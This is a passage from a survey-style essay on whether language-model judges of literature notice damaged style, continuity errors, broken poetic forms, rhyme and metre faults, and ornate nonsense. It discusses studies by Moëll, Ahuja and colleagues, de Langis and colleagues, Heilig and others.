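Scrambling is crude, and the faults that matter to editors are finer. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, damaged five famous passages by hand, from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Gabriel García Márquez's *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*, F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* and George Orwell's *1984*. Each passage got six damaged versions:

- The vocabulary version replaced sophisticated words with common synonyms.
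- The rhythm version broke varied sentences into uniform short ones.
- The imagery version took out metaphors and sensory details.
- The voice version turned the passage into neutral prose.
- The structure version simplified complex sentences and broke up continuous prose.
- The combined version did all of this at once.

The judge was DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It rated each version out of 10, and Moëll repeated the whole procedure five times. A second reasoning model, Qwen's QwQ, did it once. The average losses, compared with the originals, were as follows:

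| Damage | DeepSeek R1 | QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | 5.64 | 3.80 |
| Structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| Voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Rhythm | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Imagery | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |

On average, every kind of damage lowered the score, as one would hope. The results for individual passages are more persuasive than the averages, at least for R1. Turning Woolf's stream of consciousness into neutral prose lowered its score by 5.7 points, while the same treatment lowered the score of Orwell's plainer passage by 0.4. Flattening the rhythm lowered Fitzgerald's score by 5.4 points and Morrison's by only 0.2, which makes sense because Morrison's sentences in this passage are mostly short already. A judge that just marked down anything clumsy probably wouldn't produce this pattern.

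These numbers show less clearly what affects the judge's scores most. Moëll concludes that R1 is far more sensitive to structure than to vocabulary, but breaking up a passage's sentences changes nearly all of it, while replacing a few words with synonyms leaves most of it alone. A fair comparison would need versions that human readers found equally damaged.

The vocabulary loss of 0.41 points is also only slightly larger than R1's run-to-run variation, which was typically about a third of a point for an unchanged text, so a single run would often miss it. Moëll reports that the loss is statistically significant, but the 25 measurements behind it come from five runs on the same five passages, so they are good evidence about those passages but weaker evidence about prose in general.

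R1's combined versions lost 5.6 points, less than the 8.1-point sum of the separate losses. Moëll attributes this to the bottom of the scale, since a passage that has already fallen to 4 can't drop much further. QwQ's combined versions lost less than the versions with damage to voice alone, which is stranger because the combined versions were supposed to include that damage. QwQ's voice average covers only four passages because one evaluation failed with a connection error, but only an odd result on the fifth would close the gap. It's hard to say more from a single run.

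### When plainer is not worse

*Beloved* begins "124 was spiteful. Full of a baby's venom." In Moëll's vocabulary version this becomes "124 was mean. Full of a baby's anger." R1 took off half a point on average.

Half a point seems a lenient deduction for these changes. "Mean" is a plain word that suits a baby's grudge, and some readers like plain words. Replacing "venom" with "anger" loses more, because it removes the image of a poison that could fill a body or a house. The version as printed also leaves out the children, ending at "The women in the house knew it" where Morrison continues "and so did the children". But Moëll collected no human ratings, so we can't tell how much a careful reader would have taken off.

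The voice version, which begins "The house at 124 was haunted. It had a malevolent presence," scored 1.7 points lower than the original. Morrison lets the reader work out that 124 is a house and that something is wrong with it, while this version explains both. Most admirers of Morrison would say this ruins the opening, although a reader who hates having to guess could sincerely prefer it. The version also contains a fancier word than any in the original's opening lines, so R1 was not just rewarding long words here.

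The combined version, which begins "The house was bad. It had bad feelings," lost 6.4 points. Probably no one would prefer it, except as a text for people learning to read.

These versions leave more room for differences in taste than scrambled text does. A scrambled story no longer has a plot, characters or sentences, so readers who want any of those will not find them. The plainer Morrison still has all three, but its words are simpler, and readers disagree about how much simplicity they want. The Harvard writer's complaint about "Fog" applies fully to this kind of damage and hardly at all to scrambling, since a student of 1850 would not have chosen the shuffled Sandburg either.

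The finer tests can still be useful. One option is to change the question, as with the off-prompt stories. A lover of plain prose who is asked which version has the more vivid image should still pick the venom. Another is to hold R1 to its own standards, as Hume suggested. Its written reasoning often praised "precise vocabulary" in the texts it rated highly, yet damage to vocabulary moved its scores least. If precision mattered as much as that praise suggests, the damage should have affected the scores more. Moëll treats this as a gap between R1's stated values and what moves its scores, though its written reasons may not be the real ones.

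The fame of the passages makes these results harder to interpret. R1 named the author or book in its reasoning for most of the literary passages it read, so it may have marked down a damaged copy partly because the copy differed from a text it remembered. Moëll correctly argues that a judge going by reputation alone would have kept the damaged versions' scores high, but a judge could also use its memory of the original to find the damage.

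### Missing and misplaced sentences

Obscure stories avoid the problem of fame, and damage to the order of events is less a matter of taste than damage to style is. In *Help Me Write a Story*, a Google DeepMind project, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) damaged each of 326 very short stories in three ways. They swapped two neighbouring sentences, deleted one sentence, or machine-translated the story into German and back ten times.

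In one story, a family on vacation in Italy asks a stranger to take their photograph. "They obliged", and the picture became the family's favourite of the trip. After the swap, the picture becomes the favourite before the stranger obliges. Ten rounds of translation changed "They obliged" to "You hesitated".

Eight models then gave feedback on the originals and the damaged versions, about 1,300 stories in all. The researchers told them to write "The text is perfect as-is" if they found nothing wrong, and measured how often that verdict went to an undamaged story:

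$$q = \frac{\text{originals called perfect}}{\text{all stories called perfect}}.$$

A quarter of the stories were originals, so a model that gave the verdict at random would score about 0.25. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest, at 0.52, which means that nearly half of the stories it called perfect were damaged. GPT-4 scored 0.40, GPT-3.5 scored 0.29, and the two sizes of Bloomz, an older open model, scored at chance.

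This sounds worse than it is, because there were three damaged stories for every original. If a model calls a share $r$ of all stories perfect, and a share $q$ of those are originals, then it calls $4rq$ of the originals and $\tfrac43 r(1-q)$ of the damaged stories perfect. GPT-4 called a quarter of all stories perfect, including about 40% of the originals and 20% of the damaged versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro seldom called anything perfect, but did so for about 15% of the originals and 4% of the damaged versions. These models did respond to the damage, though they missed a good deal of it.

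Human annotators read a sample of 1,920 pieces of feedback and rated, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether following the advice would repair the damage. Ratings averaged 0.58 for stories that had been put through translation, 0.38 for swapped sentences and 0.37 for deleted ones. Translation tends to leave visibly awkward wording, whereas a reader has to follow the order of events to notice a swap and realize that something is missing to notice a deletion.

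Many stories, however, can lose a sentence without harm, so some of the models' apparent misses were probably fair verdicts. When a model had called a story with a missing sentence perfect, the annotators agreed 42% of the time, compared with 58% for the originals. Neither figure is very reliable, because the annotators often disagreed with one another.

Models were scored on whether their advice would fix the story's biggest issue. Unexpectedly, they scored lower when told to find the one problem in the story (0.44) than when asked for a sentence of feedback (0.54). Asking for a list of points and naming the kinds of problem to consider raised the score to 0.72, although a list also has more chances to include the right advice. In their own feedback, the annotators mentioned grammar and coherence more often than the models did, while the models commented more on style and on adding or removing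 information.

Finding a fault and preferring the better version are different tasks. A model might choose the original over the swapped copy every time and still be unable to explain what was wrong with the copy. Rashkin and colleagues tested only whether models could explain what was wrong.

None of these experiments tested a leading model of late 2026. Nik Khah and Bahreini used 7-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ came out in early 2025, and the models that Rashkin and colleagues tested are older still. A leading model would very probably pass the scrambled-word test, but it is much less certain how it would do with a missing sentence or with Morrison's venom.

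### Ranking poems instead of copies

A damaged copy shares its subject and most of its words with the original. Most real judging involves the harder task of comparing two unrelated texts. In an older experiment, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues tested this task with 90 poems that other researchers had collected a decade earlier (*Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, 2025). Thirty came from *Poetry*, a leading magazine, thirty from magazines that paid $5 to $10 a poem, and thirty from a beginners' page on an amateur website, where they had received no positive comments.

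Non-expert human judges had tended to rate poems from the lower tiers higher, with a correlation of –0.33 between their quality ratings and the order of the three tiers. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o did far better. The researchers gave each model 100 sets of fifteen poems, five from each tier, and asked it to rank each set by quality. Averaged over all the sets, Claude's rankings had a correlation of 0.87 with the tiers, and GPT-4o's had 0.82.

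Each poem appeared in about seventeen sets, so these figures average many readings, and a single verdict would be less reliable. When Claude had to rank all 90 poems at once, the correlation fell to 0.57, even after ten attempts. When the models saw one poem at a time and had to name its tier, Claude was right for 60% of the poems and GPT-4o for 52%, compared with 33% for guessing.

The models clearly had some basis for telling the poems apart, but it may not have been the quality of the verse. The prompts told them to list each poem by author and title, so they appear to have seen the poets' names, and a poet published in *Poetry* is more likely to be known. Publication also reflects the taste of editors. The amateur readers who preferred the beginners' poems may have perceived them well and liked them better, as some of Rigg's pupils seem to have liked the parodies.

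One pattern looks more like a failure. The researchers asked about innovativeness, explaining a high score as "This poem is not like other poems I have seen before", and about similarity, which they meant as the exact reverse. A judge should therefore rank the poems in roughly opposite orders on the two questions. Claude and GPT-4o each gave the *Poetry* poems the highest average rank on both questions and the beginners' poems the lowest.

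Perhaps the models interpreted "similar to other poems" as "like a proper poem". Otherwise, they rated the same poems as both the least and the most like what they had read before, which is a contradiction whatever their taste in poetry. The simplest explanation is that each model formed one overall impression of a poem and used it to answer every question.

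## Does the judge notice when a text breaks its own rules?

If a story says a piano is locked, nobody in it should play the piano without first unlocking it, and if a poet calls a poem a sonnet, it should have fourteen lines. These rules come from the text, so they don't depend on the reader's taste. Even a reader who forgives a breach should be able to confirm, when asked, that there is one.

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, give a formal definition for fiction. Let $F$ be the set of statements that are true in a story $f$. A statement $\phi_e$ in that set is a continuity error if the other statements rule it out:

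$$\text{isTrue}(f, F \setminus \{\phi_e\}) \Rightarrow \text{isTrue}(f, \neg\phi_e).$$

The locked piano rules out music only if we add that nobody can play a locked piano, a fact no author would bother to state. Ahuja and colleagues therefore also give a wider definition that includes the beliefs readers bring to a story. Readers with different beliefs can disagree about whether a story contains a breach, so a good test needs breaches that hardly anyone would dispute.

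### A vegetarian orders a cheeseburger

In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) gave language models 25 pairs of short stories. Psychologists wrote 18 of the pairs, and the team wrote the other seven with help from Anthropic's model Claude. The two versions of each story differ only in a passage before a target sentence. For example, Mary orders a cheeseburger in both versions of her story, but only one version first establishes that she is a vegetarian. Studies since 1993 have found that human readers notice such conflicts immediately, even when the target sentence follows naturally from the one before it.

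Six open models rated every story for coherence and, separately, for quality, on scales from 1 to 7. The researchers put each question in three wordings and ten layouts, which made 30 prompts per story. The mean ratings were as follows:

| Model | Coherence, consistent story | Coherence, contradictory story | Quality, consistent story | Quality, contradictory story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.26 | 6.03 | 4.49 | 4.39 |
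| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.47 | 4.61 | 4.97 | 4.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.63 | 6.61 | 5.35 | 5.16 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.21 | 5.53 | 4.71 | 4.50 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 6.17 | 5.00 | 4.06 | 3.75 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 6.17 | 5.97 | 5.15 | 5.09 |

The larger Llama model separated the versions best, with a reported coherence gap of 1.66 points, although its two means differ by 1.86. Four of the six models had gaps of less than a point, and no model's average for the contradictory stories fell below 4, the neutral point. The largest gap for quality was 0.39.

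The small gaps in quality ratings are weak evidence against the models, because one odd order at lunch hardly ruins a story, and some readers would find a lapsing vegetarian more interesting than a consistent one. The coherence ratings are harder to excuse, because the prompts asked how coherent or consistent the story was. A lenient reader could rate both versions highly because vegetarians do lapse, but Qwen2.5 7B gave them nearly the same rating. The team compared the models with people only on reading times, so it's unclear how large a gap human raters would have produced.

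Asking for a plain "true" or "false" didn't help. Reasoning didn't reliably help either, and it sometimes produced false alarms. For example, Qwen3 8B flagged a character called Bill doing extra workouts before and after his walks, which contradicts nothing.

### What a probe can find

The researchers also looked inside the models, first measuring the perplexity of the target sentence. Perplexity is $e^s$, where $s$ is the surprise score, the average negative log-probability per token. For every model, the sentence was less predictable on average after the contradictory passage.

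They then trained probes. As a model reads, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state $h$ and computes a weighted sum,

$$z = w \cdot h + b,$$

whose value decides whether it labels the story contradictory or consistent. The researchers fitted the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on stories with known labels, then tested the probe on stories it had not seen. Both versions of a story always went into the same group, so a probe never trained on one version and faced the other in the test. If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains information that separates the two kinds of story, although the model may not use it.

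The probes were right for 80% to 96% of stories at the last token of the target sentence, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. At the last token of the whole story, they were right for 60% to 82%. The models' own answers about coherence separated the versions with 52% to 77% accuracy. For every model, the probe at the target sentence was more accurate than the model's answers.

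That comparison favours the probe, because researchers trained it on labelled examples and chose where to apply it. The probe may also have learned to detect surprise rather than contradiction. De Langis and colleagues point out that the contradictory events are unexpected, and a good plot twist is unexpected too. Their stories can't separate the two because none contains a surprise that makes sense.

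The lower accuracy at the end of the story suggests that the models may lose information about the problem by that point. But the information could still be available at the target sentence without being copied to the end, because a model can attend to earlier tokens as it writes its answer.

### Character and setting

Ten of the 25 contradictions were between an event and its setting, as when a man wears old faded jeans to a formal restaurant. The other fifteen, like Mary's cheeseburger, were between a character's behaviour and an established trait. De Langis and colleagues conclude that models respond more strongly to contradictions with the setting. They suggest that a model can recognize these from general knowledge, but can learn a character's traits only from the story.

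If so, it would be a serious weakness in a judge of fiction, since so much of a story is true only in that story, but the evidence is mixed. Perplexity rose more in the setting stories. On the original 18 pairs, it went from 16.0 to 31.3 for the larger Llama model, compared with 6.3 to 11.7 in the character stories. But the setting sentences were harder to predict to begin with, and perplexity roughly doubled in both cases. Proportionally, breaches of setting had the larger effect in four models and breaches of character in two. The probes are better evidence, because they generally separated the setting stories more accurately.

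The human reading times are also inconclusive. People took about 1.97 seconds to read the target sentence in setting stories and 1.91 seconds in character stories, which isn't a significant difference. These averages don't show whether a contradiction slowed readers more in one kind of story, and the team had too little data to test that.

### Finding planted plot holes

Stories written for psychology experiments are short and plain. Ahuja and colleagues instead planted plot holes in published fairy tales, myths and other short stories. They had a language model divide each story into three acts and list the facts established in the first. A model then rewrote the story as if a moderately important fact were false. The researchers joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, so that the later acts contradicted the first. At least three people checked each proposed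 hole, and about 70% were kept. The benchmark has 207 stories with a planted hole and 207 untouched ones, averaging 731 words. A second set of 200 fairy tales averages about 2,700 words.

The models had to say whether each story contained a continuity error. These are the shares they got right, where guessing would give about 50%:

| Judge | Short stories | Longer stories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% |
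| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 73% | 54% |
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 64% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 53% |
| English majors | 76% | – |

The human figure comes from nine undergraduates, who read a sample of 50 of the short stories. The best model matched them. The students mostly overlooked details, while the models also miscounted surviving characters, lost track of how much time had passed and reported contradictions that weren't there. More reasoning rarely helped. For example, o1 scored 71% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69% at its highest.

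These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later results on the same short stories are much higher. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2025) raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 57% to 89% by rewarding it for correct answers. The test set had only about 62 stories, so the true figure could plausibly be from 78% to 94%.

It's less clear what the model learned, because all the flawed stories contain passages rewritten by a language model and the sound ones contain none. It could have learned to spot the rewriting, even though the filter allowed at most five changes per story. One variant of the trained model scored 85% using about eight tokens of reasoning on average, which is very little for checking the facts of a 700-word story, although it could also do some of its reasoning in hidden states. A fairer test would include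 sound stories that a model had rewritten to the same extent.

Another approach is to build a system that only looks for contradictions. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini collect suspicious passages from stories, then compare them in pairs and quote the evidence. It found 55% of the 1,000 errors planted in 200 stories, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found 17%, but they were paid a dollar a story and finished all 200 within two days, so they were probably skimming rather than unable to follow the plots.

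*When Stories Evolve* (2026) used panels of three model judges to look for contradictions in stories that grew out of simulated worlds. A judge could report a contradiction only if it identified the earlier fact, the conflicting claim, the reason both could not be true and the missing transition between them. When at least two judges gave the same definite verdict, that verdict matched the human label 85.7% of the time.

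A text often breaks its own rules only because it leaves out a transition. Ahuja and colleagues found a summary by Claude 3.5 Haiku in which a dragon begins a year-long sleep and then chases a prince. In the original story, his brothers wake him before the chase.

### Contradictions that belong in the story

Suppose a narrator swears on the first page that he never drinks, then pours his fourth whisky on the third page. This isn't a continuity error under Ahuja and colleagues' definition, which concerns what is true in the story, not what someone in it claims. The narrator is lying, perhaps to himself, and an editor who "corrected" the contradiction would spoil the story. But a judge has to notice the contradiction to work out that he is lying, and a judge that praised his honesty would have missed the point of the story.

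Judges can also object too much. Ahuja and colleagues found that some models mistook a bluff or a villain's false kindness for a plot hole. They also tried a program that compared sentences two at a time and reported any pair that seemed to conflict. It classified 53% of the stories correctly and almost never found the planted error, because sentences that clash in isolation often make sense in context.

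Li and colleagues admit that *Lost in Stories* doesn't distinguish intended contradictions from mistakes, and one of their examples shows the difficulty. A very shy pupil called Sarah stands up and announces that she is the most amazing student in the school. They count this as a consistency error, yet her classmates are then "completely surprised by this unexpected behavior". The language model that wrote the story had accounted for the change by having the other characters react to it. The story may still be clumsy because it never explains Sarah's outburst, but that is a separate flaw from inconsistency.

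Genre also changes the rules. Some models objected to magic in fairy tales, where a talking horse breaks no rule. In a realistic modern retelling, a talking horse is a problem if nobody reacts when it speaks.

In absurdist fiction, the contradiction is real and the author wants it there. In a 1997 story by the philosopher Graham Priest, a box is empty and also has something in it. A reader who understands the story will say that it contradicts itself and may add that this is why it's good. Removing the contradiction would damage the story. For such a story, test designers should ask the judge separately whether it contradicts itself and whether that is a fault. Competent readers should agree on the first question but can differ on the second.

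Readers forgive accidental contradictions too, such as Dr Watson's war wound, which is in his shoulder in one Sherlock Holmes story and in his leg in another. The narrative theorist Marie-Laure Ryan separates harmless plot holes from those that damage the plot, a distinction that Ahuja and colleagues set aside. That is reasonable for testing whether a judge notices contradictions, but not for assessing its overall score, since a reader could see the problem with Watson's wound and sensibly take nothing off.

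Some developers don't let the judge forgive contradictions. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) uses a judge to score the consistency of new chapters, and caps the score at 4 out of 10 if a chapter contains an explicit, unqualified contradiction. The rubric also tells the judge not to describe a contradiction and then award a high score, presumably because the developers expected judges to do that. With this rule in place, a high score for a contradictory chapter is much more likely to mean that the judge missed the problem or ignored its instructions, and tolerance is no longer a good explanation.

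### Tang poems in the wrong form

Poetic forms have stricter rules than plots. In the poetry of China's Tang dynasty, a quatrain has four lines and a regulated verse has eight, and each line has five or seven characters. Other rules set where the rhymes fall and how the tones of the syllables alternate.

Ma, Yao and Haensch (2025), in *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry*, had six open models write roughly 15,000 poems to order and score their own and one another's work from 1 to 5. The judging prompt explained prosody, one of the five criteria, as rhyme, tonal pattern and rhythm, and named the form each poem was supposed to take. Average scores for all six writers were above 3, and the judges were more consistent with each other on prosody than on any other criterion. Taken alone, these results would suggest that the judges understood the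 rules reliably.

Two scholars of classical Chinese poetry, one of them a lead author of the paper, then scored 150 anonymous poems, 50 from each of the three models that the language-model judges had ranked highest. Qwen's poems averaged 4.46 for prosody and Gemma's 1.72, although those judges had rated the two models nearly the same overall.

Readers can spot some of Gemma's faults without knowing how Chinese verse should sound. When asked for a regulated verse with five characters to a line, it wrote a quatrain with seven, which anyone can check by counting. In another poem, it ended the second line, where a quatrain has to rhyme, with the English word "blown". A judge marking prosody might excuse the wrong form if it took the question to be whether the poem scans as a seven-character quatrain. It's much harder to think of a standard of Tang prosody that would excuse ending a rhyming line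 with an English word.

The researchers also calculated the rank correlation between the scholars' scores and the judges' average scores. Across all 150 poems, it was 0.31 for theme, 0.30 for language, 0.23 for emotion, 0.20 for prosody and 0.10 for imagery. Among Gemma's poems alone, it was 0.62 for theme and –0.18 for prosody, which is not significantly different from zero.

The average scores are more informative than the –0.18 correlation that Ma and colleagues emphasize. The scholars gave most of Gemma's poems such low marks for prosody that the judges can't have had much of a ranking to match. The correlation was also near zero for Qwen's poems, which the scholars thought were good. The judges should have noticed the large difference between the two writers, but their scores barely reflected it.

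The scholars' scores are an imperfect reference, because the paper says in one place that a single expert rated each poem and in another that the two raters discussed their disagreements. The judges were also small, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Still, the prompt asked them specifically about rhyme and tone, so giving little weight to formal rules can't explain their scores.

### Rhyme and metre in written text

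A language model that reads a poem gets its spelling but not its sound, and in English the two often part company. Plecháč, Šeļa and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition*, gave three models 100 poems in each of seven languages and asked for lists of the rhyming words. They scored the answers with

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the reported rhymes that are correct and $R$ is the share of the true rhymes that the model found. In English, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 0.57 and 0.67 against expert annotations. The two experts scored 0.88 against each other, and a much simpler program built to find rhymes scored 0.86.

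The experts' disagreements were partly a matter of standards. They differed over whether imperfect pairs such as "memory" and "amity" count, and over how far apart two rhyming lines can be. The models' errors were often of another kind. They missed "praise" and "days", which sound alike and look different, and they grouped "she", "blue", "glide" and "alone", which share little except a final "e". No standard of rhyme, however relaxed, would put those four together. (The researchers also count "drawn" and "on" as a missed rhyme, but that one depends on your accent.)

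In one ballad, only alternate lines rhymed, but a model paired the lines as couplets and so reported that "head" rhymes with "stallion". It seems to have filled in a familiar rhyme scheme without checking the words. A judge that did this could credit a poem with rhymes it doesn't have.

The results were better in some languages. In French, Claude's agreement with one of the experts was 0.86, the same as the experts' agreement with each other. Listing every rhyme is also harder than noticing that a poem has stopped rhyming, so a model could do poorly at the first and adequately at the second. One remedy is to have a program compare the sounds. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) combines language models with rules for Modern Greek that find the stressed syllable and check whether everything after it matches.

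Recognizing a poem's form can be much easier than checking whether the poem follows the form's rules. *Poller* (2026) describes earlier work by Walsh and colleagues, who found that models accurately identified fixed forms in English, such as sonnets and sestinas. But a reader can often recognize a sonnet from its length and layout and still miss a metrical error in the ninth line.

Tiryaki (2026), in *A Lattice-Based HMM Approach to Aruz Scansion of Ottoman Poetry*, tested whether Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model, could name a poem's metre and show how each syllable fits it. Ottoman metre depends on patterns of long and short syllables, and modern Turkish spelling leaves out most of the marks that show which vowels are long. The model named the right metre for 99.9% of 1,607 poems. It fitted every syllable to the metre correctly in 63.6% of 500 lines, while a program Tiryaki built for the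 task did so in 77.6%.

That is better than it sounds, because one wrong syllable spoils a line. A reader who was right about 97% of syllables would get only about 63% of fifteen-syllable lines completely right. But a judge looking for a single metrical slip needs to read every syllable in the line correctly. It can't tell whether a particular line breaks the pattern just by knowing the metre from the poem's other lines. English spelling doesn't mark stress either, so English metre may pose a similar problem, although the Ottoman result doesn't measure the size of that problem.

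Claude's score may even be slightly too high, because Claude was one of the three models that produced the reference answers. They worked from scholarly texts with the vowels marked and the metre given. Tiryaki settled the cases where the models disagreed and checked 200 of the rest, accepting 95.5% of those 200.

### Breaking the metre on purpose

Ottoman poets had names for departures from the metre. The most common is *imâle*, in which a short syllable fills a long position and the reader stretches the vowel. *Zihaf*, in which the reader shortens a long vowel, is rare. Such a "flaw" could count as a permitted freedom or as the mark of an unskilled poet, depending on the origin of the word, the period and the poet's standing. When a line doesn't scan, an editor also has to consider that it may contain a misprint.

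A judge that finds an irregular line still has to interpret it, and competent readers can disagree about how. The metre of Milton's *Paradise Lost* has five beats to the line, but one line about hell begins "Rocks, caves, lakes, fens, bogs, dens" and has about eight heavy syllables. Most critics admire the effect, though a reader who wanted smooth verse could find the line ugly.

To test whether a judge detects the irregularity in Milton's line, one could write a smooth replacement and ask which version follows the metre more strictly. Readers should choose the replacement whether or not they like Milton's line. If the judge also chooses it, but prefers Milton's line when asked which is better, it has detected the irregularity and accepted it. If it can't tell which line is more regular, its praise for Milton's is no evidence that it detected the broken metre.

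## Is a liking for ornate, AI-typical prose a failure or a taste?

A novelist who writes "the sky bled amber" instead of "the sun set" breaks no rule, and a judge that prefers her version may have missed nothing. People complain both that language-model judges admire text that sounds literary but means nothing, and that they favour prose that makes sense but reads like most other stories by language models. The first complaint comes much closer to describing a failure of discernment.

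### Nonsense that sounds literary

Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, published an experiment on literary nonsense in August 2025 and has since extended it to OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. AFP described the work in *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, published in The Star.

Heilig began with a plain text about a man who notices a surveillance camera, which opens "The man walked down the street. It was raining". Heilig made increasingly far-fetched variations of it, using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate them out of 10 for literary quality. GPT gave a high rating to one of the most extreme, in which a "corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and photons whispered prayers. Heilig repeated the tests many times, and the models consistently rated the nonsense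 higher, even with their reasoning features switched on.

AFP's report gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. The plain text is also easy to outscore. A reader might give it 2 out of 10 and the whispering photons 3 without thinking much of either. The high marks for the most extreme phrases are more worrying.

The variations also change two things together. As they get further from the original they gain ornament and lose sense, and a reader who loves ornament might think that a fair trade. To separate the two, one could write four versions of a scene:

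| | Makes sense | Makes no sense |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The man walked down the street. It was raining. | The rain walked down the man. It was street. |
| Ornate | Rain lacquered the street, and the man raised his collar against it. | Rain collared the lacquer, and the street raised its man against it. |

Let $J(o,m)$ be the judge's score, where $o$ is 1 for an ornate version and 0 for a plain one, and $m$ is 1 for a version that makes sense and 0 for one that doesn't. If the question is about literary quality, $J(1,1)-J(0,1)$ measures the judge's taste for ornament, and either sign is defensible. Now suppose the question is how clearly each version tells the reader what happened, and over many scenes the scores come out as

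$$J(0,1)-J(0,0) \gg 0 \quad\text{but}\quad J(1,1)-J(1,0) \approx 0.$$

This judge detects nonsense in plain prose but misses it in ornate prose. That is hard to call a taste, because even a reader who loves descriptions of lacquered streets can tell that the last version doesn't say what the man did.

Another of Heilig's results comes closer, as it stands, to a sign of incapacity. When he added nonsense to an argument and asked GPT to evaluate it, the nonsense could raise or lower the evaluation. A lower mark is reasonable, since gibberish makes an argument harder to follow, but a higher one is hard to excuse, because the nonsense gave no reason to believe the conclusion and GPT was no longer being asked to judge literary quality.

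After publishing his August 2025 experiment, Heilig noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had seen his work and changed the model to recognise the phrases. They could also have entered the training data without anyone intending it, and "literary experiment" is a reasonable description of a phrase about whispering photons. A model that recognises a particular sentence hasn't necessarily become better at noticing nonsense, so anyone repeating the test should write new sentences and preferably keep them private until the test is over.

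Rare words don't raise every judge's scores equally, since DeepSeek R1 lowered its scores very little when Moëll replaced rare words with common synonyms. But R1 is a different model, and removing rare words from a good passage differs from adding many to a bad one.

### Ern Malley's defenders

Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in Heilig's research, told AFP that nonsense can disrupt an AI's judgment. But he wasn't sure that people are very different, since almost all forms of intelligence have blind spots.

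Literary history gives him some support. In 1943 two Australian poets, James McAuley and Harold Stewart, invented a dead mechanic called Ern Malley and wrote his collected poems, by their own account in an afternoon and evening. They took words and phrases at random from the books on their desks and copied some lines from a report on draining mosquito breeding grounds. They wanted to find out whether admirers of modernist verse could tell it from nonsense. Max Harris, the young editor of the magazine *Angry Penguins*, thought Malley was a major poet and gave him a special issue in 1944, after which the hoaxers told the newspapers what they had done.

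Harris kept defending the poems after he learned how they were written. So did the English critic Herbert Read, who argued that someone who sets out to fake works of imagination convincingly has to use real poetic gifts, and may end up writing real poems. The American poet John Ashbery later admired them too. All three knew about the hoax and still liked the poems, so their liking looks like a taste rather than a failure to notice the hoax.

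Their case is better than it may sound, because some of the poems do have meaning. The first poem in the collection, about Dürer's view of Innsbruck, reworks one that McAuley had earlier written in earnest. Its speaker sees the town and then finds that another artist has already seen it, which a reader can follow without any special theory of poetry. Neither the hoaxers' intention nor their method settles whether a given poem has a meaning.

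Harris's first verdict, before the exposure, is harder to assess. Critics still argue about whether he responded to what was on the page or read into it a tragic young genius who didn't exist. If he praised a coherence the poems didn't have, he failed in the same way as a judge that takes Heilig's photons for a well-made scene. Shevlin's remark is a good argument against treating this failure as peculiar to machines, but a human precedent doesn't make the failure a matter of taste.

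Nonsense can also be the point of a text. Czech readers value their tradition of nonsense poetry for its playfulness and invention, and English readers have Lewis Carroll. Half the nouns and adjectives in "Jabberwocky" are made up, but the grammar and metre are regular, and anyone can tell that a boy goes out, kills a monster and brings home its head. An admirer of the poem would notice at once if someone scrambled its grammar or let the monster win. Researchers could test whether a judge reads nonsense verse or merely approves of odd words by making changes like those and asking about the metre or the story.

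The Bulwer-Lytton Fiction Contest, which began at San José State University in 1982, invited people to write the worst possible opening sentence for a novel. A typical entry starts a grand comparison and then wrecks it, along these lines:

> Her eyes were two deep pools, not the municipal kind with the lanes roped off on Thursdays, but the kind where they had found Gerald.

Someone could rate that sentence very high for comic timing and very low for romance. A judge that calls it "a haunting meditation on the beloved's gaze" has missed the joke, even if its score agrees with the contest's. Researchers can't tell from the score alone whether a reader enjoyed the comic collapse or didn't notice it. They have to ask what the sentence is meant to do, or use pairs in which a small edit removes the joke but keeps the ornate prose.

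### The house style of language models

Most AI-written fiction doesn't contain phrases like "whispering photons." *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) describes a characteristic textual "feel" and a much narrower range of meanings than human writers have, and finds simple, consistent patterns in how short word sequences recur.

AI stories resemble one another in structure as well as wording. Researchers quoted in 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* found that Claude's plots escalate weakly, GPT overuses dream sequences and Gemini tends to describe characters from the outside. The models' stories still cluster together when the researchers compare narrative structure, while human stories are more spread out.

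Some theories of literature give a reader good grounds for disliking this. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) draws on the philosopher Roman Ingarden, who held that literary works contain "spots of indeterminacy" that readers have to fill in, and on Umberto Eco, who praised works that refuse a single interpretation. The plain draft about the piano has such spots, since it leaves out whose funeral it was and why Ida dusts an instrument she never opens. A model that continued the draft might well fill in these details.

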